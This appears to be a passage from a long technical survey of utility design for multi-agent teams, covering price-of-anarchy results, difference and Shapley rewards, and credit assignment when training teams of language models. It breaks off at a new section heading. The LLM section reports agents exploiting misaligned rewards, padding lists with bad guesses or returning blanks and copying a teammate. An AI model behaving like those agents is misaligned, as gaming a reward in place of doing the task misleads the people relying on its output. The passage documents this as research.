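Marginal contribution has this form, although W does not. An agent adds a resource's full value when it is the only one on it and nothing when it shares the resource, so f(1) = 1 and f(j) = 0 for every j > 1. This rule lets the designer reproduce the equilibria of a common-interest design without telling any agent what W is, but it is less clear whether those equilibria are good.

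Every choice of f produces a potential game. The potential is the sum of v × [f(1) + … + f(j)] over all resources, where j is the number of agents on each. Best responses therefore always converge to an equilibrium, though it may be a poor one.

### Two small teams

Suppose resource A is worth 1, B is worth 0.9 and C is worth 0.1. Agent 1 can pick A or B, and agent 2 can pick A or C. The best joint choice is (B, A), worth 1.9.

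Under a common-interest design, the team can get stuck at (A, C), where W is 1.1. W falls to 1.0 if agent 1 alone moves to B or agent 2 alone moves to A. Now let f(2) = 0.418, so that two agents sharing a resource each get 41.8 per cent of its value. Agent 2 gets 0.1 at C and would get 0.418 at A, so it joins agent 1 there. Agent 1 then gets only 0.418 at A, so it leaves for B, where it gets 0.9. W is now 1.9, and neither agent can gain by moving again. An agent maximising W would not have made agent 2's move, because it temporarily lowered W to 1.0.

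The same rule makes a second team worse off. Agent 2 can pick only A, which is still worth 1. Agent 1 can pick A or B, and B is now worth 0.3. Under a common-interest design, agent 1 picks B and the team gets 1.3. With f(2) = 0.418, agent 1 gets 0.418 from sharing A but only 0.3 from taking B alone, so it picks A and the team gets 1.0.

A designer who knew the team in advance could choose the right rule for it, or even reward every agent for playing its part in the optimum. But, as Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games*, rewarding agents this way requires solving the whole problem first, and again whenever something changes. Ramaswamy and colleagues assume that the designer must fix f before knowing the agents, their lists or the values. They judge f by its worst-case price of anarchy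 and worst-case price of stability over all such games.

### The trade-off between the worst and the best equilibrium

Let m be the largest number of agents that can share one resource. For any f that never increases, Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that

price of anarchy = 1/(1 + χ),

where χ is the largest of the numbers j f(j) − f(j + 1), for j from 1 to m − 1, and (m − 1) f(m).

At an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching to its part of the optimum. Summing this condition over all agents shows why the price of anarchy cannot be lower. A resource with j agents on it contributes j f(j) times its value to the agents' current total utility. If the optimum also uses that resource, it contributes at least f(j + 1) times its value to the sum of what each agent would get by switching alone, and the difference is at most χ times its value. (If all m possible agents are already there, an agent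 counted as switching to it is staying put, which gives the term (m − 1) f(m).) If the optimum does not use the resource, the difference is at most 1 + χ times its value. Resources that only the optimum uses contribute their full value to the switching sum. The value the equilibrium misses is therefore at most χ times the value covered in both, plus 1 + χ times the value covered only at the equilibrium. Adding the value covered in both shows that the optimum's W is at most 1 + χ times the equilibrium's.

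The best f makes χ as small as possible, which means making all the terms equal: f(j + 1) = j f(j) − χ. If χ is too small, this sequence eventually grows instead of shrinking, and the final condition fails. Martin Gairing found the optimal rule in 2009:

f(j) = (j − 1)! × [R + 1/j! + … + 1/(m − 1)!] / [R + 1/1! + … + 1/(m − 1)!], where R = 1/((m − 1)(m − 1)!).

When j = m, only R remains in the upper bracket. With m = 10, the values of f(j) start at 1, 0.418, 0.254 and 0.180 and fall to 0.065 at j = 10. If at most two agents can share, f(2) is 0.5, which leads to the same moves in both examples. As m grows, χ approaches 1/(e − 1), or about 0.58, and the price of anarchy approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Marginal contribution has χ = 1, so its price of anarchy is 0.5.

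The price of stability has a similar formula, the smallest value of 1/(1 + (j − 1) f(j)) for j up to m. The second team above shows where this comes from. If one agent cannot leave a resource worth 1, and j − 1 others each have a private alternative worth slightly less than f(j), the others all choose the shared resource, and the team gets 1 instead of nearly 1 + (j − 1) f(j).

Both ends of the trade-off now follow. A price of stability of 1 requires f(j) = 0 for every j above 1. That is marginal contribution, so the price of anarchy is one half. The highest price of anarchy requires Gairing's rule, under which (m − 1) f(m) equals χ. The price of stability is then 1/(1 + χ) too, so a price of anarchy of 1 − 1/e forces a price of stability of 1 − 1/e. Ramaswamy and colleagues also give the exact frontier in between. For large m it includes these points:

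| Guaranteed price of anarchy | f(2) | f(3) | f(4) | Best possible price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.632 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

The last step has the worst trade-off. It raises the price of anarchy by only about 0.01 and lowers the price of stability by 0.09, so a designer would rarely want to take it.

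Whether to favour the price of stability or the price of anarchy depends on how the agents learn. The price of stability matters if the team can wait for log-linear learning to find the optimum, as it does under marginal contribution. Under Gairing's rule, waiting may not help. In the second team, the potential is 1.418 when both agents are on A and 1.3 at the optimum, so log-linear learning favours the worse outcome. The rule suits agents that stop at the first equilibrium they find.

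### What a little more information buys

The trade-off holds for rules that use only local knowledge. Ramaswamy and colleagues avoid it by also telling each agent the value of the best resource on its own list that no other agent has taken, and the value of the best untaken resource in a wider neighbourhood. This neighbourhood includes the lists of all agents that have currently chosen a resource the agent could pick, the lists of all agents that have chosen a resource those agents could pick, and so on. If the best value on the agent's own list is at least as high as the neighbourhood's, the agent uses marginal contribution. Otherwise it uses Gairing's rule.

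In the first team, agent 2 is at C, and the best resource it can have to itself is worth 0.1, while agent 1, at A, could take B, worth 0.9. Agent 2 should therefore push agent 1 off A, and Gairing's rule leads it to do so. In the second team, B is the best untaken resource nearby and agent 1 can take it, so agent 1 uses marginal contribution and stays there. The combined rule guarantees a price of stability of 1 and the full price of anarchy of 1 − 1/e. A common-interest design cannot match these guarantees, even though it assumes that every agent knows W.

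Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the extra information as minimal but leave open whether less would be enough. Each agent receives only one number from outside its own list, but that number can depend on a chain of lists that runs through the whole team, and it changes as agents move.

### Finding the best utility by linear programming

Coverage is a special case in which a second agent on a resource adds nothing. In other problems, extra agents can help. For example, if j drones search the same area and each independently spots a fire with probability p, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − (1 − p)^j, which rises with j. In the general problem, a resource of value v with j agents on it contributes v × w(j) to W, where w(1) = 1, and each agent may pick a set of resources. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, find the best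 f for any problem of this kind.

The worst game can be found without searching through every possible game, because most of the detail doesn't matter. To compare an equilibrium with an optimum, we label each resource by three counts: p agents use it only at the equilibrium, q use it only at the optimum, and s use it at both. (Here p no longer stands for a probability.) W at the equilibrium, W at the optimum and the sum of the agents' equilibrium conditions depend only on the total value of the resources with each label. The worst game is therefore the solution of a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The program scales W at the equilibrium to 1 and maximises W at the optimum over the values for the labels.

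Adding up the equilibrium conditions loses no information. One agent's large loss from switching could otherwise hide another's gain, but for any solution, Paccagnan and colleagues can arrange the agents in a circle and spread the resources evenly among them. All agents then face the same condition, so if the sum holds, each condition holds.

Every linear program has a twin, its dual, with the same answer. In the dual, f appears in a way that lets the computer choose it at the same time. Konda, Chandan and Marden (2021), in *Mission Level Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Resource Allocation*, write it out, with an extra factor for agents whose estimates of the values are noisy. Without that factor, the task is to choose f and the smallest number z such that

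w(q + s) + p f(p + s) − q f(p + s + 1) ≤ z w(p + s)

for all whole numbers p, q and s that add up to between 1 and n, with f(1) = 1 and w(0) = f(0) = f(n + 1) = 0. The best price of anarchy is 1/z. For coverage, setting p = j, q = 1 and s = 0 gives 1 + j f(j) − f(j + 1) ≤ z, and setting p = n − 1, q = 0 and s = 1 gives 1 + (n − 1) f(n) ≤ z. These are the conditions that define χ, with z = 1 + χ.

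The program has n + 1 unknowns, and its number of constraints grows as n² once redundant ones are removed. Its size does not depend on how many options each agent has. Paccagnan and colleagues also show that smoothness, the tool behind the guarantees for noisy sensors, gives bounds that are too pessimistic unless the agents' utilities add up to W.

Running the program gives a number for one w at a time. Chandan and colleagues give a formula that covers every w with diminishing returns. Curvature, c, measures how far the value of an additional agent falls:

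c = 1 − (w(n) − w(n − 1))/w(1).

Agents' utilities can be designed so that the price of anarchy is at least 1 − c/e, where the curvature c measures how much an agent's contribution can shrink when others also contribute. For coverage, c = 1 and the guarantee is 1 − 1/e. If three drones each spot a fire with probability 0.3, the third adds 49 per cent of what the first does, so c = 0.51 and the guarantee is 0.81. For the whole class of problems with curvature up to c, no centralised polynomial-time algorithm has a better guarantee unless P = NP. Distributing the decisions therefore does not lower the best worst-case guarantee that is achievable in polynomial time.

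However, the guarantee applies once the agents have reached an equilibrium, and reaching one can take extremely long when their sets of options are arbitrary. Chandan and colleagues note that the same ratio holds for coarse correlated equilibria, a looser concept that covers the average play of agents who would not have done better by sticking to any single option. Efficient learning algorithms can reach these equilibria.

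### Utilities that must add up to W

Some designers must also divide real money, such as a common cost or profit, so the utilities have to add up to W at every joint choice. Game theorists call such utilities budget-balanced. In *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, Marden and Wierman (2013) prove that if utilities must be local, scalable and budget-balanced, guaranteeing that an equilibrium exists requires computing a Shapley value. They also prove that no such design can guarantee that the optimum is an equilibrium.

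An agent's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the agents could arrive. With 20 agents there are more than 10^18 orders, so the calculation can be impractical. It is easy in coverage, where only the first agent to arrive adds anything. Each of j agents is equally likely to be first, so the Shapley value is an equal share and f(j) = 1/j.

The optimum can fail in the second team. When two agents are on A, their utilities must add up to 1, so one of them gets at least 0.5. The designer cannot know in advance which agent will have an alternative. If the agent with the larger share has an alternative worth 0.3, it will prefer to stay on A.

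Budget balance weakens the efficiency guarantees in coverage problems. Putting f(j) = 1/j into the two formulas gives 1/(2 − 1/m) for both the price of anarchy and the price of stability. For large m both are close to one half, so equal shares are no better than marginal contribution at the worst equilibrium and much worse at the best equilibrium. Paccagnan and colleagues argue that budget balance makes sense for sharing costs but matters little for engineered teams, where a utility is just a number in a program.

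Where budget balance is unavoidable, Marden and Wierman overcome both limits by adding a state to the game, so that utilities can depend on more than the current joint choice. In coverage, for example, the state can record who reached each resource first. If the first arrival gets the full value and later ones get nothing, the utilities add up to W. A newcomer to an occupied resource gets nothing, which is its marginal contribution, so in the second team agent 1 has no reason to leave B. Equal sharing could not do this because it treats the newcomer and the agent already there alike.

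### Agents that cannot see each other

So far, each agent could count the others on any resource it might pick. Jamming, a broken radio or the cost of communication can make that impossible. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, prove that in coverage, if even one agent cannot see one other, the best possible price of anarchy falls from 0.63 to at most one half. Suppose agent 1 cannot see agent 2, which can only pick A, worth 1. Agent 1 can pick A or B, and B is worth slightly less than 1. Agent 1 sees no other agent on either resource, so it picks A, and the team gets 1 instead of nearly 2. No choice of f can prevent this, because f depends only on the agents that agent 1 can see.

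The theorem allows for any lists of options, including lists that let the two agents choose the same resource. An information gap between two robots would not do this damage if they were at opposite ends of a forest and could never cover the same segment.

More gaps in what agents can see do not always weaken the guarantee. If at least one agent in every pair can see the other, marginal contribution still guarantees half of the optimal value. This covers a team in which the agents form a line and each sees only those ahead of it.

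The guarantee falls when agents cannot see the whole team. In *The Cost of Denied Observation in Multiagent Submodular Optimization*, Grimsman, Seaton and colleagues (2020) call an agent blind if it sees no other agents but others can still see it, and isolated if no others can see it either. In their example, five agents use their marginal contributions as utilities, and each can choose a shared resource worth 5 or a private one. The private resources are worth 1, 3, 2, 4 and 6 for agents 1 to 5, respectively.

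| Condition | Agents on the shared resource | W at the worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum, for comparison | 1 | 20 |
| All can see | 4 | 17 |
| 3, 4 and 5 blind | 3 and 4 | 15 |
| 3, 4 and 5 isolated | 2, 3 and 4 | 12 |

When agents 3 and 4 are blind, they crowd onto the shared resource because each assumes it is alone there. Agent 5 does no harm when blind, since its private resource is worth more anyway. If the other agents cannot see agents 3, 4 and 5, agent 2 makes the same mistake as agents 3 and 4.

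Grimsman and colleagues show that when d agents in a large team are blind or isolated, the price of anarchy across all the valid-utility games introduced earlier is exactly 1/(2 + d). It rises to 1/(1 + d) if the agents use marginal contribution and at least one of the d is blind rather than isolated. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* found numerically, for coverage with 15 agents, that no utility does better than marginal contribution when some agents are blind. Singh and Brown then proved this for coverage teams of any size with at least one blind agent. Gairing's rule therefore loses its advantage once one agent is blind, and the common-interest equilibria become the best available.

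These results come from a larger version of the linear program. The designer groups agents into classes whose members see the same agents and are seen by the same agents. Each resource has a label with three counts for each class, and each class can have its own f. With two classes of 7 and 8 agents, the program has 13,000 constraints. If all 15 agents differ in what they see, each forms its own class and the program has about a billion constraints. The method works for any network in principle, but in practice only for those with a lot of symmetry.

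### Failures that nobody planned for

A designer often fixes the utilities before knowing which links will fail. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* tests the effect of assuming that none will. In the test, 15 agents use the full-information rule, which is the f that would be best if everyone could see everyone, and w(j) is the square root of j. When some or all of the agents become blind or isolated, the price of anarchy stays close to the best that any utility designed for the damaged network could achieve. Singh and Brown find the same for other powers of j. Marginal contribution does better than the full-information rule when w is close to coverage, and worse when additional agents still add a lot. These are calculations for particular networks, not a general proof.

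In some problems, letting agents see one another does not improve the worst-case guarantee. Singh and Brown prove that if each additional agent on a resource adds at least as much value as the one before, as when a task needs many agents, the price of anarchy is at most n/w(n), whatever the network. Agents reach this bound by ignoring one another and valuing each resource as if they were alone on it. However, the guarantee is weak, at 0.1 for ten agents with w(j) = j².

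Outside these structured problems, even a slight gap in what an agent sees can do great harm. Brown and colleagues consider an agent that loses sight of one other agent whose choices barely affect it. The agent no longer knows its exact payoff, so it uses an estimate, such as the average or minimum of the payoffs it might be getting. For every reasonable way of estimating, there are potential games in which all the equilibria become arbitrarily bad, however weak the link between the two agents was. The small error changes a close decision, other agents respond, and the team ends up with a much worse outcome. Under log-linear learning, the damage has a limit that depends on the number of joint choices, as does the loss in games close to a potential game. If every agent loses sight of the same unimportant agent, a common-interest design keeps its good outcomes under log-linear learning, because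 all the agents misjudge the situation in the same way.

Some networks also leave the agents with no pure equilibrium. Suppose three agents share two resources worth 1 each and use marginal contribution. Agent 1 sees only agent 2, agent 2 sees only agent 3, and agent 3 sees only agent 1. Each wants to be on a different resource from the agent it sees, but three agents can't all manage this with two resources, so they never stop switching. Like the noisy robots' cycle, this switching doesn't reduce the value covered, because the agent that moves always leaves behind the one it saw, and both resources stay covered. Singh and Brown's guarantee excludes games without pure equilibria, and they suggest studying the long-run behaviour of learning rules instead.

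### Choosing in groups

If the two agents in the first team can choose together, they move directly from (A, C) to (B, A). Ferguson and colleagues study teams in which groups of up to k agents choose together to maximise W. A k-strong equilibrium is a joint choice where no such group can raise W by changing its own members' choices. It is an ordinary equilibrium when k = 1 and the optimum when k = n, the total number of agents. Under a common-interest design, the optimum is always a k-strong equilibrium.

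For coverage teams whose agents pick sets of resources, the guarantee works out as

price of anarchy with groups of up to k = (n − 1)/(2n − 1 − k).

If k randomly chosen agents at a k-strong equilibrium switch to their parts of the optimum, W cannot rise. Each resource that the optimum uses and the equilibrium misses is gained with probability at least k/n. A resource that both use is lost only if the group includes the agent covering it at the equilibrium but not the agent covering it at the optimum, which has probability at most k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)). A resource that only the equilibrium uses is lost with probability at most k/n. Since the expected gain cannot exceed the expected loss, the missed value is at most (n − k)/(n − 1) times the value covered in both, plus the value covered only at the equilibrium. The formula follows, and some games attain it exactly.

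With 20 agents, the guarantee is 0.50 for agents that move alone, 0.51 for pairs, 0.56 for groups of five and 0.79 for groups of fifteen. Groups need nine agents to reach the 0.63 that Gairing's rule guarantees for agents that move alone. If a team can form only small groups, a better utility raises the guarantee more than conferring does. Ferguson and colleagues combine the two by using linear programs to design utilities for groups, and often find a clear improvement over groups that maximise W.

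Small groups do better in typical problems than in the worst case. Ferguson and colleagues simulated 25 agents choosing among sets of 100 resources, in a problem where a few agents on the same resource help one another but too many interfere. Larger groups, of up to five agents, reached higher welfare on average, both early on and in the long run, but needed more calculation for each move. Small groups reached modest levels of welfare with fewer evaluations of W.

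The computation needed grows steeply with the size of the group. Five agents with ten options each must compare 100,000 joint options before making one move. Even if each of 20 agents has only two options, confirming that no group of nine can improve W means checking 167,960 groups with 512 joint options each. The members of a group must also be able to work out how W changes when they all move, which requires more of the shared knowledge that these teams lack.

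## Teams of learners for which one shared reward is too noisy

Some designers own every agent and can compute W after each round, so they could give every agent W as its reward. But agents that cannot work out their best responses have to learn the value of their options by trial, and W is a noisy measure of that value because it depends on every agent's choices.

Suppose 100 agents each choose with equal probability between an option that adds 1 to the shared reward W and one that adds nothing. Each choice has a variance of 1/4, and the choices are independent, so W has a variance of 25. One agent's choice accounts for 1 per cent of that. An agent can compare its two options by averaging the rewards that followed each. The other 99 agents contribute a variance of 24.75 to every trial, so after m trials of each option the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(49.5/m).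 The true difference is 1, and reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes about 200 trials of each option. A team of n agents needs 2(n − 1) trials of each option for the same precision, so learning time grows roughly in proportion to team size.

Those 200 trials would be enough only if the other agents kept choosing at random. But they are learning too, and as they improve, W rises regardless of what this agent does, so the option it tried most recently looks better than it is.

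### Aligned and learnable

Tumer and Wolpert studied such teams at NASA under the name "collectives". In their survey of the field, *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, they say a private utility should be factored, or aligned with W, and learnable, which means that the agent can tell from its rewards which options are good. They measure learnability as the average change in the utility when only the agent's own choice changes, divided by the average change when only the other agents' choices change. If all 100 agents in the example use W as their utility, this ratio is about 0.09.

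Marginal contribution does much better. W is a sum in this example, so subtracting what W would be without the agent leaves only the agent's own 1 or 0. The other agents' choices no longer affect the reward, so the ratio is infinite and one trial of each option is enough.

Tumer and Wolpert note that a collective cannot in general be factored and also have infinite learnability for all its agents. In the matching game described at the start, for example, an agent should choose A if its partner chooses A, and B if its partner chooses B. A utility that did not depend on the partner would rank A and B the same way in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them. Whenever an agent's best option depends on what the others do, an aligned utility has to vary with the others' choices, and that variation is noise to an agent that cannot see those choices.

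Tumer and Wolpert's aristocrat utility compares an agent's actual choice with its average choice. Under mild approximations, it is the most learnable of the utilities that subtract from W something the agent cannot influence. It requires evaluating W for every option the agent might have taken, whereas marginal contribution needs only one extra evaluation, with the agent absent or fixed at some default. An older name for marginal contribution is wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him.

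Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, stress that removing the agent is a purely mathematical step. The designer deletes the agent's choice from the record, leaves everyone else's as it was, and puts the result into the formula for W. Despite the name, the designer doesn't have to predict how the others would have behaved in the agent's absence, but does need the formula. If W is a measurement, such as a grade that an outside examiner gives to the team's finished work, the only way to find its value without the agent may be to run the team again.

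### A bar with seven nights

Wolpert and colleagues tested the idea on a version of economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem. Each week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night with y visitors is worth y × e^(−y/6), which is highest at six visitors and falls towards zero as the bar fills up. W is the sum of these values over the week. There are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold in a week.

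Each agent keeps a running estimate of what each night pays, adjusts it after every visit, and mostly picks nights with high estimates, exploring less as time goes on. The experimenters kept this learning rule the same and compared three rewards:

- The selfish reward is an equal share of the value of the night the agent attended.
- The shared reward is W for the week.
- The difference reward is the agent's marginal contribution, which is the value of its night minus the value that night would have had with one visitor fewer.

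Under the selfish reward, each visitor gets e^(−y/6), so every agent looks for the emptiest night. The agents are in equilibrium when they have spread out evenly, with 24 on each night, and W is then about 3.1. The optimum, about 13.2, puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, which becomes worthless. A selfish agent would leave the crowded night, but an agent rewarded for its marginal contribution would stay, because leaving would not improve that night and joining another as its seventh visitor would slightly lower that night's value.

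The results, averaged over 50 runs, matched this reasoning. With the selfish reward, W was poor and got worse as the agents learned. The shared reward and the difference reward both led to the optimum, but the shared reward took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. In a second version, only one night of the week had any value, and the selfish agents all crowded into it and destroyed that value. The shared reward took 1,250 weeks in this version, still more than four times as long as the difference reward.

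The difference reward also needed less information than the shared reward. The other six nights cancel out in the subtraction, so an agent only needs the attendance for the night it went. The shared reward requires someone to collect the attendance for the whole week and send the total to every agent.

### When the others react

Marginal contribution is aligned because the subtracted term does not depend on what the agent does. This independence fails if other agents respond to the agent's choice. Wolpert and colleagues built such a case by giving each leader two followers who always choose the same night as the leader. W is the sum, over all leaders, of a value that depends on the nights chosen by the leader and its two followers.

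For example, suppose a trio is worth 10 if all three go on night A and 4 if all three go on night B, and the formula for W gives two followers without a leader 9 on night A and 0 on night B. The leader's marginal contribution is then 10 − 9 = 1 on night A and 4 − 0 = 4 on night B. The leader picks B, the followers go along, and the trio gets 4 instead of 10. Choosing B also changes the subtracted term from 9 to 0. The outcome therefore depends on the values of situations that cannot arise, since the followers never attend without their leader.

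Wolpert and colleagues chose the values in the experiment so that leaders maximising their marginal contributions would make W as low as possible. W started low and fell further as the agents learned. To fix this, they treated each leader and its two followers as one unit with a single utility, equal to W minus what W would be without those three agents. Nothing outside the unit reacts to what the unit does, so the subtracted term is constant again.

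The designer did not have to know who followed whom, because a program could infer the groups from the agents' past choices. After 500 weeks, it put the agents whose choices were most strongly correlated into groups of three, and W rose to the optimum almost at once. With randomly drawn values, regrouping after 2,000 weeks briefly lowered W and then also led to the optimum. This remedy suits small, stable groups. If everyone reacted to everyone else, the only safe group would be the whole team, and its utility would again be W, with all its noise.

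### Language models trained as a team

The same problem now arises in teams of language models. Developers often train a single model by letting it write many answers, scoring them automatically and making the text of high-scoring answers more likely. When several agents produce one answer together, they all have to learn from a single score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists several training systems that simply give every agent the team's score.

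*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) measures how much noise a shared reward causes. In its teams, every agent answers the same school mathematics problem, and a router picks one answer to be graded. The paper proves that subtracting from the shared reward any quantity that does not depend on an agent's own answer leaves that agent's average training update unchanged. Marginal contribution subtracts such a quantity, so it gives the same average update as the shared reward and can help only by reducing noise.

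Rewarding only the agent whose answer the router picked is a selfish reward, and it does change the direction. Suppose the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8 and agent 2 otherwise. If both answers are right, removing agent 1 would not change the team's reward, so agent 1's marginal contribution is 0, but its selfish reward is 0.8 on average. If agent 1 is wrong and agent 2 is right, agent 1's marginal contribution is −0.8 and its selfish reward is 0. In both cases the selfish reward is 0.8 higher than the marginal contribution, which is the average reward agent 2 loses because the router usually picks agent 1.

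The designer still has to know what the team would have scored without the agent, and nobody has graded the answers the router passed over. One standard estimate corrects for this by dividing by the router's probability of picking each answer. As the router learns to favour some agents, its probabilities of picking the others become small and the estimate becomes erratic. Ben-Gal and Tong found it 1.9 times as noisy as the shared reward early in training and 15 times as noisy later. The exact marginal contribution, computed by grading every answer, was about a quarter as noisy as the shared reward early on and half as noisy later.

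The size of the team made the difference in training. With three agents, the shared reward raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points and two versions of marginal contribution by 3.3 and 3.4, over seven runs each, and the differences were within chance. Marginal contribution had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward in teams of three, 0.15 times in teams of six and 0.09 times in teams of nine. (These figures are for a router that picks at random, which keeps the estimate stable.)

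Ben-Gal and Tong preregistered their predictions for teams of nine. Each team contained identical copies of an agent that saw the same problems and rewards but learned from different signals, so chance affected all the copies equally. The copy trained on marginal contribution beat the copy trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. It also tolerated larger training steps. At one step size, 4 of 10 copies trained on the shared reward ended more than five points below where they started, while none of the copies trained on marginal contribution did. The random router also removed the bias of the selfish reward, and the experiment could not distinguish that reward from marginal contribution.

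In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the agents produce a joint list instead of competing to be picked. Teams of four or eight copies of a small model search software documentation for pairs of passages that contradict each other. The experimenters have planted the contradictions, so they can score the list. If it has r pairs, h of them correct, and there are t planted pairs to find, its F1 score is 2h/(r + t), which rewards finding many pairs and penalises wrong ones. Precision is the share of listed pairs that are correct. After 40 training steps, the teams scored as follows, in per cent:

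| Reward in training | Precision, 4 agents | F1, 4 agents | Precision, 8 agents | F1, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.3 | 10.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 |
| Agent's own score | 12.2 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Team's score | 15.3 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| Shapley credit | 58.4 | 15.9 | 49.7 | 20.1 |

The selfish reward failed because it is misaligned. Adding a pair raises an expected F1 score if the chance that the pair is correct exceeds half the current score. Suppose the team's score is 0.20 and one agent's own list would score 0.04. The team should list only pairs with more than a 10 per cent chance of being correct, but the agent raises its own score by adding any pair with more than a 2 per cent chance. Under this reward, the agents added many bad guesses to the list.

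The shared reward has no such flaw, since it is the team's F1 score itself. Yet eight agents trained to raise that score lowered it from 19.5 to 15.8. Every agent received the same number whether it had added a good pair or a bad one, and 40 steps were too few to tell these apart. Shapley credit pays each agent its average marginal contribution, or Shapley value, so it charged each wrong pair to the agent that had listed it. (The full reward also included a quarter of the team's score and passed some credit on to agents whose messages others had built on.)

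The case for individual credit is weaker in smaller teams. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs in which a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. The Thinker's reward was the pair's score minus the Solver's score when working alone. The same calculation can't be done for the Solver, because without the Solver there is no answer to grade, so its reward was a mixture of the two scores. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, this method beat the shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four models tested. On a smaller set of competition problems, it did better by 10 to 15 points for three models and worse by 12.5 for the fourth. Each result comes from a single run, and the individual credit used more computation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) reports a similarly modest gain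 from Shapley credit in teams of a planner and several workers, with an average score of 32.6 against 30.8 for the best method without it.

A shared reward can also fail for reasons other than noise. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a system in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns and every turn gets the same final reward. After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank or repeated what the planner had written, and accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent. The agent was not saving itself effort, as a free rider who finds work burdensome would. Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to a term that divides each training update by the number of turns, which favours short conversations over equally successful long ones. Removing the term helped but did not fully solve the problem.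 *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes another technical fault, in which training can become unstable if the rewards of agents with different roles are measured against one common average.

### Accepting some misalignment

Shapley credit did best in the search for contradictions, although it is slightly misaligned. If two agents list the same pair, each gets half the credit, but the second listing adds nothing to the team's score. An agent can therefore gain by repeating a teammate's pair when listing a less certain pair of its own would have helped the team more. Neither marginal contribution nor the team's score would reward the repetition, but agents rewarded with the team's score could not learn from it.

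*Overcoming Communication Restrictions in Collectives*, an older paper by Tumer and Adrian Agogino, shows how far a designer can take this trade. Its experiment put 100 agents in a congestion game much like the bar problem, in which each resource is most valuable with five users. Each agent can see the choices of only some of the others, so it cannot compute its exact marginal contribution. Tumer and Agogino compared several substitutes for it over 25 runs.

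One substitute reward takes the true W, which a central station broadcasts, and subtracts the value that the visible agents would produce without the agent being rewarded. This reward is perfectly aligned with W, but most of the noise remains because W includes the effects of all the hidden agents and the subtracted term does not. Agents using it learned slowly and stopped improving early. They did worse when they could see half of the team than when they could see a twentieth of it, because the subtracted term was then large enough to affect the reward but was still wrong.

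Another substitute does without the broadcast and has each agent estimate resource use across the whole team from the part it can see. An agent that sees 40 per cent of the team and counts four users on a resource assumes there are ten, and computes its marginal contribution from that figure. The estimate is sometimes wrong, so this utility is not fully aligned, but the same estimate appears in both terms of the subtraction and most of the noise cancels. This utility gave the best results at most levels of communication, up to 75 per cent closer to the optimum than other utilities with the same information. The aligned utility did better only when agents could see less than about a tenth of the team.

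Learnability does not help if the misalignment is large. A third substitute counts only the visible agents and does not scale the count up. An agent that sees 70 per cent of the team would therefore count about five users, the ideal number, on a resource that has seven. Agents with this utility did well at first, but W then fell steadily as they became better at maximising their misaligned utility.

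Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, quantify how much misalignment a team of language models can tolerate. They split a task into K parts, give each part to a separate agent with its own reward, and compare the number of training examples the team needs with the number one large model would need to learn the whole task. If the parts are independent, the number of examples the team needs depends only on the hardest part. With K equal parts, each handled by a model 1/K as large, the team needs about 1/K as many examples as the single model. If later parts build on earlier ones, errors in one part carry over to the next, and the same team may need K² times as many examples as the single model.

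A designer can treat dependent parts as independent anyway, at the price of rewards that do not quite add up to the true one. Let the mismatch be the largest difference between the average of the agents' rewards and the true reward, for any task and any answer. The best solution can look worse than it is by that amount, and an inferior one can look better by the same amount. Training on the agents' rewards can therefore mislead the team by up to twice the mismatch. To guarantee a result within a given tolerance of the best, the number of examples must grow in proportion to

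1/(tolerance − 2 × mismatch)².

With a tolerance of 0.10 and no mismatch, four equal agents need a quarter of the examples that the single model needs. A mismatch of 0.025 quadruples that number, so they need as many as the single model. With a mismatch of 0.05, no number of examples is enough for a guarantee.

Su and Wu's experiments fit the general pattern. Two agents learned faster than a single model when each was given one of two unrelated mathematics problems that had been joined together, but more slowly when one agent wrote the reasoning and the other the answer. However, the theory compares upper limits on the number of examples needed, which may be far above the actual number. The mismatch, like the β of Konda and colleagues, also includes errors that would never change an agent's choice.

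In the example of the 100 agents, suppose a designer replaces W with a noiseless private reward in which the difference between an agent's two options is off by up to 0.2. The agent then chooses wrongly only if the true difference is smaller than 0.2, and the team loses less than 0.2 from the mistake. With W as its reward, the agent would need about 1,240 trials of each option before the standard error of its comparison fell to 0.2, and the other 99 agents would have to keep their strategies fixed in the meantime.

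## Drivers, tolls and preferences the planner does not know

A designer who owns a team of learners can rewrite their rewards, but a road planner can only charge drivers tolls, pay them or recommend routes. How well these measures work depends on preferences the planner does not know, such as how much time each driver would give up to save money.

### Pigou's two roads

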